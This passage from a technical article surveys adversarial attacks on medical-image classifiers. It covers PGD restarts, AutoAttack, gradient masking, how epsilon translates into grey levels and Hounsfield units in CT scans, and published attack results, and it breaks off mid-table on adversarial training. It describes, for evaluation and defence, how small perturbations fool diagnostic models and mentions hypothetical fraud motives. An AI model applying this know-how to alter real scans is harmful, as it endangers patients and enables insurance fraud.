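Doldo and colleagues also object to the original comparison because a PGD run that has entered a cycle wastes its remaining steps, which could be used for a new random start. When they used those steps for restarts, accuracy under attack fell by at most about a third of a percentage point.

### Random starts and restarts

PGD follows the same path every time it starts from the original image. Random starts give it different paths, so testers can run the attack from many of them and count it as successful on an image if any run fools the model. If each run independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model on a given image, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 20 runs and nearly 100% for 1,000.

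Restarts can matter more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and lowered accuracy to 52.9%. The evaluator used only 1,000 images, but the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The small drop from extra steps alone had suggested that the search was complete. Some images resist even very long attacks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) classes an image as hard to attack only if the attack still fails after 2,000 steps.

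Mądry and colleagues used restarts in 2017 to explore the loss inside the ball. In 20 runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose quickly and then leveled off. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five of handwritten digits and five from CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers.

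The runs found more than one peak in the loss, and the epsilon ball seemed to contain many separate peaks of similar height. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

Attack runs that end with similar losses can still produce different classifications if those losses are near the point where the classification changes. On the handwritten digits, the model's accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

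### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly higher peaks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them. They expected a network that resists PGD to resist all the attacks then in use.

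Croce and Hein tested that expectation with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps changes that help, without using gradients.

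The conjecture held up fairly well for the models that Mądry and colleagues trained. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and the digit model's from 89.6% to 88.5%. The digit model's accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack alone and 90.6% under each version of Auto-PGD. The conjecture covers only gradient attacks, so the Square Attack result does not refute it, but it shows that a model that resists PGD may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

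PGD was much weaker against some other defences. AutoAttack brought accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The choice of loss could matter far more than the step size. On one CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, PGD with steps of ε/4 left 85.7% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.5% with Croce and Hein's alternative.

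Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%. Computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixels do not move at all. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single classification. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

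$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the ratio is −3/6, or −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The formula requires at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses requires four. Neither works for a medical model with only two outputs, "disease" and "no disease". A tester has to use another loss for such a model, such as the difference between the two scores, which does change when the scores are scaled.

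*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so the user does not have to choose a step size, but these settings are not tailored to unusual defences.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model has adversarial images within the ball but its gradients do not lead an attack to them, so PGD fails even though the model is not robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9% and partly broke the seventh. They found no masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains the network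 on images produced by PGD.

A defence can keep an attack from getting useful gradients in three ways. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values before classification. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The attacker can run the rounding as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Other defences transform the image at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit, and the attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem in other variables.

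Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Random sampling in the ball finds adversarial images where PGD finds none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

The ball for a larger ε contains the ball for a smaller one, so a good search should do at least as well in the larger ball. At ε = 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ball contains every possible image, including images that the model assigns to other labels. If PGD still fails there, the search has missed adversarial images that exist.

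A lack of improvement with more steps is harder to interpret. It can mean that the attack has found nearly everything it can, that it is stuck in a cycle, or that the gradients are useless. Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how far the search still has to go, which for a perturbation δ is

$$c = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g .$$

The measure is the largest further rise in the linearised loss available inside the ball. With ε = 4 and slopes of (0.05, −0.02, 0.01), it is zero for the perturbation (4, −4, 4), because every pixel is already at the limit that raises the linearised loss most. For (4, −4, −4) it is 0.08, because the third pixel is at the opposite limit. In tests of the measure, images with lower values fooled the model more often. But the measure is also zero when the gradient is zero, so if a masked gradient stops an attack at its starting point, the attack looks as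 if it has finished.

Attacks that don't use gradients can find adversarial images that PGD misses. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 attacks, and it kept 69.1% accuracy against L1 PGD. The Pointwise Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced its accuracy to 8.4% within the same bound. Poor settings can also cause PGD to miss adversarial images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that one family of defences looked robust against PGD with default settings, but a search over many settings, with many restarts, found adversarial images that the default attack had missed.

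Some attacks fail because of the software. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD routines in four widely used libraries returned the last image of a run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. They recommend keeping the best image from the whole run. They also flag a search as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in its best loss. They mention two published defences that had been tested with few steps of PGD, one with only seven and the other with only ten.

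Passing these checks does not prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some defences mask their gradients without showing these signs. Pintor and colleagues say that their own indicators cannot prove robustness either, because they detect only known kinds of failure. They compare the indicators to software tests, which cannot prove that a program has no bugs.

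## How large is epsilon in the units of a medical image?

A paper's epsilon is measured on whatever scale the program used for pixel values, and medical studies use several, so an ε of 0.03 can mean almost 8 grey levels out of 255 or fewer than 2. CT scans need a further conversion, from grey levels to physical units of X-ray attenuation.

### From one number scale to another

After dividing grey levels by 255 to get a value x between 0 and 1, a program often subtracts a constant m and divides by a constant s:

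$$z = \frac{x-m}{s}$$

The attack's ε may apply to the image x, with pixel values scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, or to the normalized image z = (x − m)/s. Subtracting m shifts the original and altered images equally, so only the division by s changes the size of the difference between them. A change of ε in z is therefore a change of sε in x, or 255sε grey levels.

If m and s are both 0.5, z runs from −1 to 1, so an ε measured in z is half as large on the scale from 0 to 1. Other programs set m and s to the mean and standard deviation of the training images. For networks pre-trained on photographs, s is typically about 0.225.

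| Scale on which ε = 0.03 | Share of the full range | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 0 to 1 | 3% | 7.7 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Divided by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 0.7% | 1.7 |

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tried ε values from 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 and chose 0.02 for their main experiments. That is 1% of the range, or about 2.6 grey levels. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, state that their ε of 2/255 is also on the scale from −1 to 1. It therefore allows a change of one grey level, whereas the same ε on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow two.

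Even when a paper says its images were normalized, the same ε could mean different numbers of grey levels. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* normalizes images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 and uses ε values up to 32/255. That maximum is 32 grey levels if the limit applies before normalization and 16 if it applies afterwards. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) ran PGD with ε = 0.004 on normalized CT, mammography and MRI images. That is one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but if they run from −1 to 1 it is half a level, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

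Some programs divide each scan by its own standard deviation, a common practice for MRI. The same ε then allows larger changes in scans with larger standard deviations. With ε = 0.03, each pixel can change by up to 0.8 of a grey level in a scan whose standard deviation is 0.1, and by up to 2.3 grey levels in a scan whose standard deviation is 0.3.

The scale also affects the clipping step of PGD. If m is 0.406 and s is 0.225, black is −1.80 and white is 2.64. A program that clips these values to the range 0 to 1 turns every black pixel into a mid-grey of about 104, whatever the value of ε. The proof that clipping never enlarges a change assumes that the original pixel lies within the clipping range, but −1.80 is outside it.

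### How a scanner file stores a pixel

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files. According to NEMA's specification for the format, *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), each CT pixel has a single value stored in 16 bits, of which 12 to 16 are used. Twelve bits allow 4,096 values and 16 bits allow 65,536, compared with 256 for an ordinary 8-bit image.

The file also contains a slope and an intercept, which convert the stored value into Hounsfield units (HU):

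$$\text{HU} = \text{slope} \times \text{stored value} + \text{intercept}$$

The Hounsfield scale measures how strongly a material attenuates X-rays, with water at 0 Hounsfield units (HU) and air at about −1000. LITFL's teaching page *Abdominal CT* lists fat at around −100 HU, soft tissue at 50 to 100, and bone at 300 to more than 1000. An example file in *DICOM*, a documentation page for the image-analysis software ITK, stores 12 bits per pixel with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1000, so its values can run from −1000 to 3095 HU in steps of 1 HU.

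If a program maps a range of 4,096 HU onto the scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 is about 128 HU. An attack could then move a pixel of water above the usual range for soft tissue or below that of fat. Each of the 256 grey levels in an 8-bit copy of the scan covers 16 HU.

For some CT images that combine several X-ray energies, NEMA recommends a much wider 16-bit range, from −8192 to 57,343 HU. Titanium implants reach about 15,000 HU, and clipping such values to fit 12 bits can disrupt later analysis. If a program scaled this 16-bit range to between 0 and 1, an epsilon of 8/255 would be about 2,056 HU, roughly the difference between air and dense bone.

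### Display windows

A screen cannot show thousands of values as clearly distinct greys, so an image viewer spreads a chosen range of HU, called the display window, over the greys from black to white. Radiopaedia's *windowing ct* lists a typical brain window with a centre of 40 HU and a width of 80 HU, which makes everything below 0 HU black and everything above 80 HU white. Typical settings vary somewhat between hospitals and manufacturers.

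Programs that prepare CT scans for a neural network can also apply a window. If ε is on a scale from 0 to 1, its value in HU is ε times the window width. An ε of 8/255 is then 12.5 HU for an abdominal window 400 HU wide and 2.5 HU for the brain window.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* applies ε = 0.01 to a normalized image. The model's task is to detect inserts with contrasts of 45 and 55 HU in a plastic test object. If the normalized range covers 4,096 HU, an ε of 0.01 is 41 HU, nearly as much as the fainter insert's contrast. If the range covers 400 HU, the same ε is only 4 HU.

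Once a perturbation is in the stored scan, its size in HU is fixed, but its size on the screen depends on the window. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) gives the default conversion from a value x to a displayed grey y, which for greys from 0 to 255 is

$$y = 255\left(\frac{x-(c-0.5)}{w-1}+0.5\right)$$

where c is the centre and w the width. Values outside the window become pure black or pure white. Inside it, each HU adds 255/(w − 1) grey levels, or about 3.2 in the brain window. Narrowing the window therefore magnifies every difference in the image, including the perturbation.

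The table uses Radiopaedia's window widths. Its last column follows a single 12.5 HU change from window to window.

| Window | Width in HU | 8/255 of the width, in HU | Grey levels shown for a 12.5 HU change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 12-bit range | 4,096 | 128 | 0.8 |
| Bone | 1,800 | 56 | 1.8 |
| Lung | 1,500 | 47 | 2.1 |
| Abdomen, soft tissue | 400 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Liver | 150 | 4.7 | 21 |
| Brain | 80 | 2.5 | 40 |
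| Stroke | 40 | 1.3 | 82 |

An attack limited to 8 grey levels (12.5 HU) in the abdominal window can produce differences of 40 levels when a radiologist switches to the brain window. How noticeable these are also depends on the surrounding noise and anatomy. Switching windows can hide the change too, since fat at −100 HU is black in the brain window and stays black after a change of 12.5 HU.

A small perturbation of a windowed image may require a larger change in the stored scan. Suppose a bone pixel has a stored value of 1000 HU. The abdominal window ends at 250 HU, so the pixel appears pure white. If the attack darkens it by 8 grey levels, which span about 12.5 HU in this window, the new grey corresponds to about 237 HU. To reproduce that grey, the stored value would have to fall by about 763 HU. If it fell by only 12.5 HU, to 987.5 HU, the pixel would stay white and this part of the perturbation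 would disappear.

Very small changes may also be impossible to store. Radiopaedia lists a second stroke window only 8 HU wide, in which 8/255 is a quarter of an HU. A file with a slope of 1 stores only whole HU, so rounding to the nearest one would erase the perturbation.

Other scans may not have a single conversion factor for the whole image. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2026c* (2026), digital X-ray images typically have a very high dynamic range, and a viewer may display them through a non-linear curve. With the S-shaped curve in the DICOM standard, a small change in pixel value half a window width from the centre changes the displayed grey level less than half as much as the same change at the centre.

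### The L2 norm grows with the image

An L-infinity limit has the same meaning per pixel for any image size, but an L2 limit does not. If every one of n entries changes by ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, three per pixel. At ε = 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation can reach 12.2. For a greyscale image, the maximum is 1.0 at 32 by 32 pixels, 7.0 at 224 by 224 and 16.1 at 512 by 512.

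Conversely, a fixed L2 limit gets stricter per pixel as the image grows. An L2 ε of 0.5, typical for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, allows every entry to change by about 2.3 grey levels. In a 224 by 224 colour image, the same ε allows every entry to change by only a third of a level. Dividing the L2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change, which can be compared across image sizes.

Many networks expect three colour channels, which complicates the count for greyscale scans. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* copies its greyscale images into three channels, which multiplies the maximum L2 norm of the perturbation by √3 without adding any information about the patient. An attack may also change the three copies differently. A CT file stores only one value per pixel, so the three changes must be combined before they can be saved. Their average is still within ε, but it has not been tested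 on the model and may not fool it.

### The model reads a smaller copy

Most studies attack a reduced copy of the scan, often 224 to 512 pixels a side, so the epsilon bound applies to that copy and not to the image the clinician reads. Bortsova and colleagues reduced chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels and photographs of the retina to 512 by 512. The CT model observer works on images reduced from 512 by 512 to 256 by 256. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used ε = 4/255 on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, including CT slices of organs.

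To apply the perturbation to the full-size scan, someone would have to enlarge the perturbation and add it to the original. Enlarging the altered small image instead would produce a blurred scan, and the blurring alone could change pixel values by far more than ε.

Whether the enlarged perturbation stays within ε depends on the interpolation method. Repeating pixels adds no new values, so the perturbation stays within ε. Bilinear interpolation also keeps it within ε, because it averages neighbouring pixels using positive weights that add up to 1. Bicubic interpolation can exceed ε because it gives some neighbours negative weights. Midway between two pixels, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If ε is 8 grey levels, changes of −8, 8, 8 and −8 produce a change of 10, and interpolating in both directions can produce as much as 12.5.

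The L2 norm usually grows even when the L-infinity norm does not. If each pixel becomes a block of 10 by 10 equal pixels, the L2 norm is ten times as large.

The model's software would then reduce the altered scan again, and the model would receive the intended perturbation only if the reduction exactly undid the enlargement. Even a small mismatch can weaken the attack. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), enlarging photographs from 330 to 331 pixels a side stopped adversarial images from transferring effectively.

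Conversely, a bound on the downsized copy may do little to limit changes to the full-size scan. Common resizing methods use only a few of the original pixels, as Andrew J. (2020) explains in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, which shows a picture of a sloth that turns into a shark when a standard routine reduces it to 299 by 299 pixels. When bilinear resizing without smoothing shrinks an image tenfold in each direction, it reads at most 4 of every 100 pixels. The rest could change completely without affecting the model's input. Averaging all the pixels avoids this problem, although large changes of opposite sign can still cancel.

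### Rounding and compression

Rounding can push a perturbation past ε by up to half a level. For a scan that covers 4,096 HU, half a level is 0.5 HU in a 12-bit file and 8 HU in an 8-bit copy. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding makes almost no difference to attacks with large perturbations and is most likely to undo attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes.

Lossless compression preserves the bound because it returns the same pixels, but JPEG compression usually does not preserve it. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Each rounding error spreads over the whole block, and several errors can add up in one pixel, so JPEG can move even an unattacked scan more than ε from its original. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* tests JPEG compression separately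 from adversarial attacks, as one of several kinds of image corruption. A tester who compresses an attacked image with JPEG has to measure the perturbation again on the decompressed image.

### Conversion table

Each row gives the same perturbation limit on different scales. The HU columns apply when the program mapped the stated range onto values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest possible L2 norm of the perturbation for a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

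| ε on 0 to 1 | Grey levels | ε on −1 to 1 | ε after dividing by 0.225 | HU, 4,096 HU range | HU, 400 HU window | HU, 80 HU window | Maximum L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 (0.0039) | 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 (0.0078) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 32 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 41 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 (0.0157) | 4 | 0.031 | 0.070 | 64 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
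| 8/255 (0.0314) | 8 | 0.063 | 0.139 | 128 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 (0.0627) | 16 | 0.125 | 0.279 | 257 | 25 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| 32/255 (0.1255) | 32 | 0.251 | 0.558 | 514 | 50 | 10 | 48.7 |

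## How badly do medical-image models fail under these attacks?

A white-box PGD attack that changes no pixel by more than a few grey levels can cut an undefended medical classifier's accuracy from about 90% to zero. Researchers have shown this for models that read eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Results for other models range from slight damage to complete failure. Much of that variation comes from how each study measured ε, how hard it searched for a damaging change and which label it attacked.

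### The first demonstrations

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on prominent medical systems of the time. The classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in eye photographs, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. All three were ResNet-50 networks trained to classify everyday photographs before their medical training. The researchers attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about 5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and half that if they run from −1 to 1.

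| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy under white-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy under transferred PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| AUC on unaltered images | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| AUC under transferred PGD | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.071 |

The white-box attack also reduced the AUC to zero, which always happens when a two-class model gets every image wrong. Average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on the unaltered images, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would probably have missed these errors.

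For the transfer attack, Finlayson and colleagues computed the perturbations on a second model with the same architecture. This favours the attacker, but they argue it is realistic because most successful medical models start from the same few pre-trained networks.

They also tested adversarial patches, patterned squares that cover part of the image. A patch is visible and exceeds the epsilon bound, but a single pattern works on many images. White-box patches cut accuracy to below 1% on all three tasks. As a control, they pasted in patches from the real images that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class. Accuracy then stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image did not alone cause the failure.

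### Motives, and the question of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues thought that medicine offered unusual incentives for such attacks. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers often demand proof of a diagnosis before they pay. If an insurer relied on a model for that proof, a dishonest dermatologist could alter skin images until the model's diagnosis justified unnecessary surgery. A drug company could alter scans used to measure tumour size in a trial. An insurer might alter mildly positive eye photographs to avoid paying for operations.

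A fraudster could instead submit another patient's scan, but software could catch the swap because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can identify people almost as well as fingerprints. An adversarial image would pass that check, since it still matches the right patient. Fraud would be especially hard to catch in borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a reviewer could not easily show that the model's answer was wrong.

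The paper presents these scenarios as hypothetical. It mentions a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, but as an example of existing fraud that involved no attack on a model. The experiments described below used research models, so they cannot show whether anyone has attacked a system in clinical use. Finlayson, Beam and Kohane returned to the subject in *Science* in 2019.

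One proposed defence, which needs no change to the model, is for the scanner to store a hash of each image's pixels at capture. Any later change to them, however small, would almost certainly give a different hash. This check would miss a patch on the camera lens, because the patch alters the picture before the camera records it.

### Tumour slides and the vision transformer

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared ResNets with vision transformers on microscope slides of tumours. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start.

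The main task was to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes. The team trained the networks on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from another hospital, averaging the predictions for 100 small tiles per slide. A second task was to distinguish two types of stomach cancer. The table shows the AUC under PGD.

| ε | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
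|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The same attack therefore did far more damage on the harder task, where the model was less accurate to begin with.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but these values are tiny on any of the usual scales. An ε of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.19 if they run from −1 to 1. If the original tile had whole grey levels, saving the attacked version as an 8-bit image would round every pixel back to its original value, so the attack works only on the decimal values inside the program. The result measures how sensitive the model is and does not describe an altered image that someone could put in a hospital's files.

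The team also tested how strong the noise must be for a person to notice it. They attacked three kidney tiles at 50 strengths, with ε from 0 to 0.5, and asked one doctor, who was blinded to the attack, whether any noise was detectable. Fitting a curve to the answers gave a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for perturbations computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for those computed on the transformer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these thresholds equal 48 and 33 grey levels. If the program had divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.225, they would be 11 and 7.

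The ratio between threshold and attack is the same on every scale. The ResNet threshold was 127 times the ε of the strongest attack in the table, and the transformer threshold was 87 times that ε, so the attack would remain far below both thresholds even if they were off by a large amount. But the thresholds come from one doctor and three tiles, which is too few to show how much they vary between observers or tissues. The doctor judged only whether noise was present and did not make a diagnosis.

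### Are transformers inherently robust?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded from these results that vision transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommended them for clinical pathology. The table gives their success rates, the share of 450 kidney tiles on which PGD succeeded, which support a weaker claim. BiT is a larger convolutional network that was pretrained on more images.

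| ε | ResNet | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

At the three small values of ε, PGD succeeded between three and seven times as often on the ResNet as on the transformer. At ε = 0.1 the two success rates were nearly equal, although 0.1 is still below both of the doctor's thresholds.

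The team measured smaller gradients in the transformer than in the ResNet, which would explain this pattern. With smaller gradients, a tiny perturbation raises the loss less, but a larger ε can make up for that. The team also found that the transformer separated the cancer subtypes more clearly in its internal features, and that an attack did not visibly change which regions of a tile the model relied on.

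The success rates at ε = 0.1 look too low for undefended networks. Finlayson and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 models on every image with an ε of 0.02. AutoAttack is normally a harder test than PGD alone, yet at ε = 0.0015 it succeeded on slightly fewer ResNet tiles (48.7% against 50.2%). Either the attacks did not find the most effective perturbations or the measure of success missed some of the models' errors, so the transformer may be easier to fool than it appears in the table.

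### CT, mammography and MRI

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), Joel, Umrao and colleagues trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, to recognise malignant lung nodules on CT, malignant breast lesions on mammograms, and brain metastases on MRI. For comparison, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their PGD attack took ten steps of size ε/4.

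| ε | CT | Mammography | MRI | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 60.0% |

Accuracy stops falling near each model's original error rate. The MRI model was wrong on 6.4% of images before the attack and right on 6.4% after it. For mammography both figures are 23.6%, and for CT they are 24.6% and 25.6%. The attack seems to have flipped nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, which became right.

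An attack on the correct label would leave wrong answers wrong and push accuracy towards zero, as it did for Finlayson and colleagues. The pattern instead fits an attack on the model's own prediction, so the 25.6% accuracy remaining on CT is not a sign that the model resisted.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, repeats the figures for ε = 0.004 as evidence of instability. The MRI model's attacked accuracy is the lowest of the three only because its clean accuracy was the highest, so these figures make it look the most fragile, even though it kept the most accuracy at ε = 0.001. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this confusion by also reporting a fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. That ratio would be close to 100% for all three cancer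 models.

The perturbations were again very small. Joel and colleagues scaled the pixels to have a variance of 1, so their ε is measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation of pixel values cannot exceed half their full range, so ε = 0.004 is at most 0.2% of that range, or about half a grey level out of 255.

They also used the attack to identify images the model was more likely to misclassify. For each image they measured the smallest ε at which PGD changed the prediction, then set aside the 20% of images with the lowest values. Accuracy on the remaining, unaltered images rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammography and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. Images whose predictions change at a small ε are probably close to the model's decision boundary, where it makes more mistakes. A hospital could send those cases to a radiologist.

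### Are medical models easier to fool than others?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argued that medical-image models can be more vulnerable to attack than natural-image models. They used ResNet-50 on the same three diseases as Finlayson and colleagues. At ε = 1/255, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on eye photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. On chest X-rays, even ε = 0.3/255 reduced it to 0.6%. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so if ε is on that scale too, 1/255 is half a grey level.

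They contrasted this with photographs, citing Kurakin and colleagues' finding that attacks often need an ε above 8/255. But that figure is for targeted attacks on a classifier with many labels, while the medical attacks only had to switch the prediction to the other of two labels. A fairer comparison is Doldo and colleagues' untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs. In the median successful attack, no pixel changed by more than 3/255. This gap is much smaller, and part of it may come from the size of the steps.

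The comparison by Joel and colleagues is better matched because it used the same attack and network type throughout. At ε = 0.002, the CIFAR-10 model lost about 4 percentage points and the medical models lost between 48 and 69. But CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and in the linear account of adversarial images, the effect of a fixed ε grows with the number of pixels. If the medical images were larger, their size could explain some of the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the same ε can allow different grey-level changes in different datasets.

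One explanation from Ma and colleagues is that some medical images have fine biological texture across the whole picture. Their gradient maps showed larger sensitive areas in medical images than in photographs. They call this explanation partial, because photographs can have complex textures too.

They put more weight on network size. A ResNet-50 designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories may be far too complex for a choice between two diagnoses. In their plots, the loss rose steeply around individual medical images and stayed nearly flat around photographs. But the plots do not show that network size caused the steepness. In the tumour study, PGD did not consistently succeed more often on BiT than on the smaller ResNet, and the transformer was the hardest to fool at small ε despite its many parameters. A direct test would train small and large networks on the same scans and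 attack both.

The chest X-ray model's baseline performance is also odd. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 94.0% but its AUC was only 0.61, which suggests that most of the images belonged to one class and the model had learned little about the disease. Its collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence of how a good chest X-ray model would behave.

It is therefore plausible, but not established, that medical models are unusually fragile. There is much stronger evidence that many of them fail at an ε of one grey level or less.

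### Adversarial training

The most common defence trains the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and the expectation is an average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in the ball that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

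In practice, for each batch of images, the developer uses PGD to raise the loss by changing the pixels, then takes one ordinary training step that changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this weight update because, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. The update is approximate, since PGD finds a good perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. Training this way also takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own gradient.

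Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their networks against PGD with ε = 0.0015 and then attacked them at the same ε.

| AUC | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
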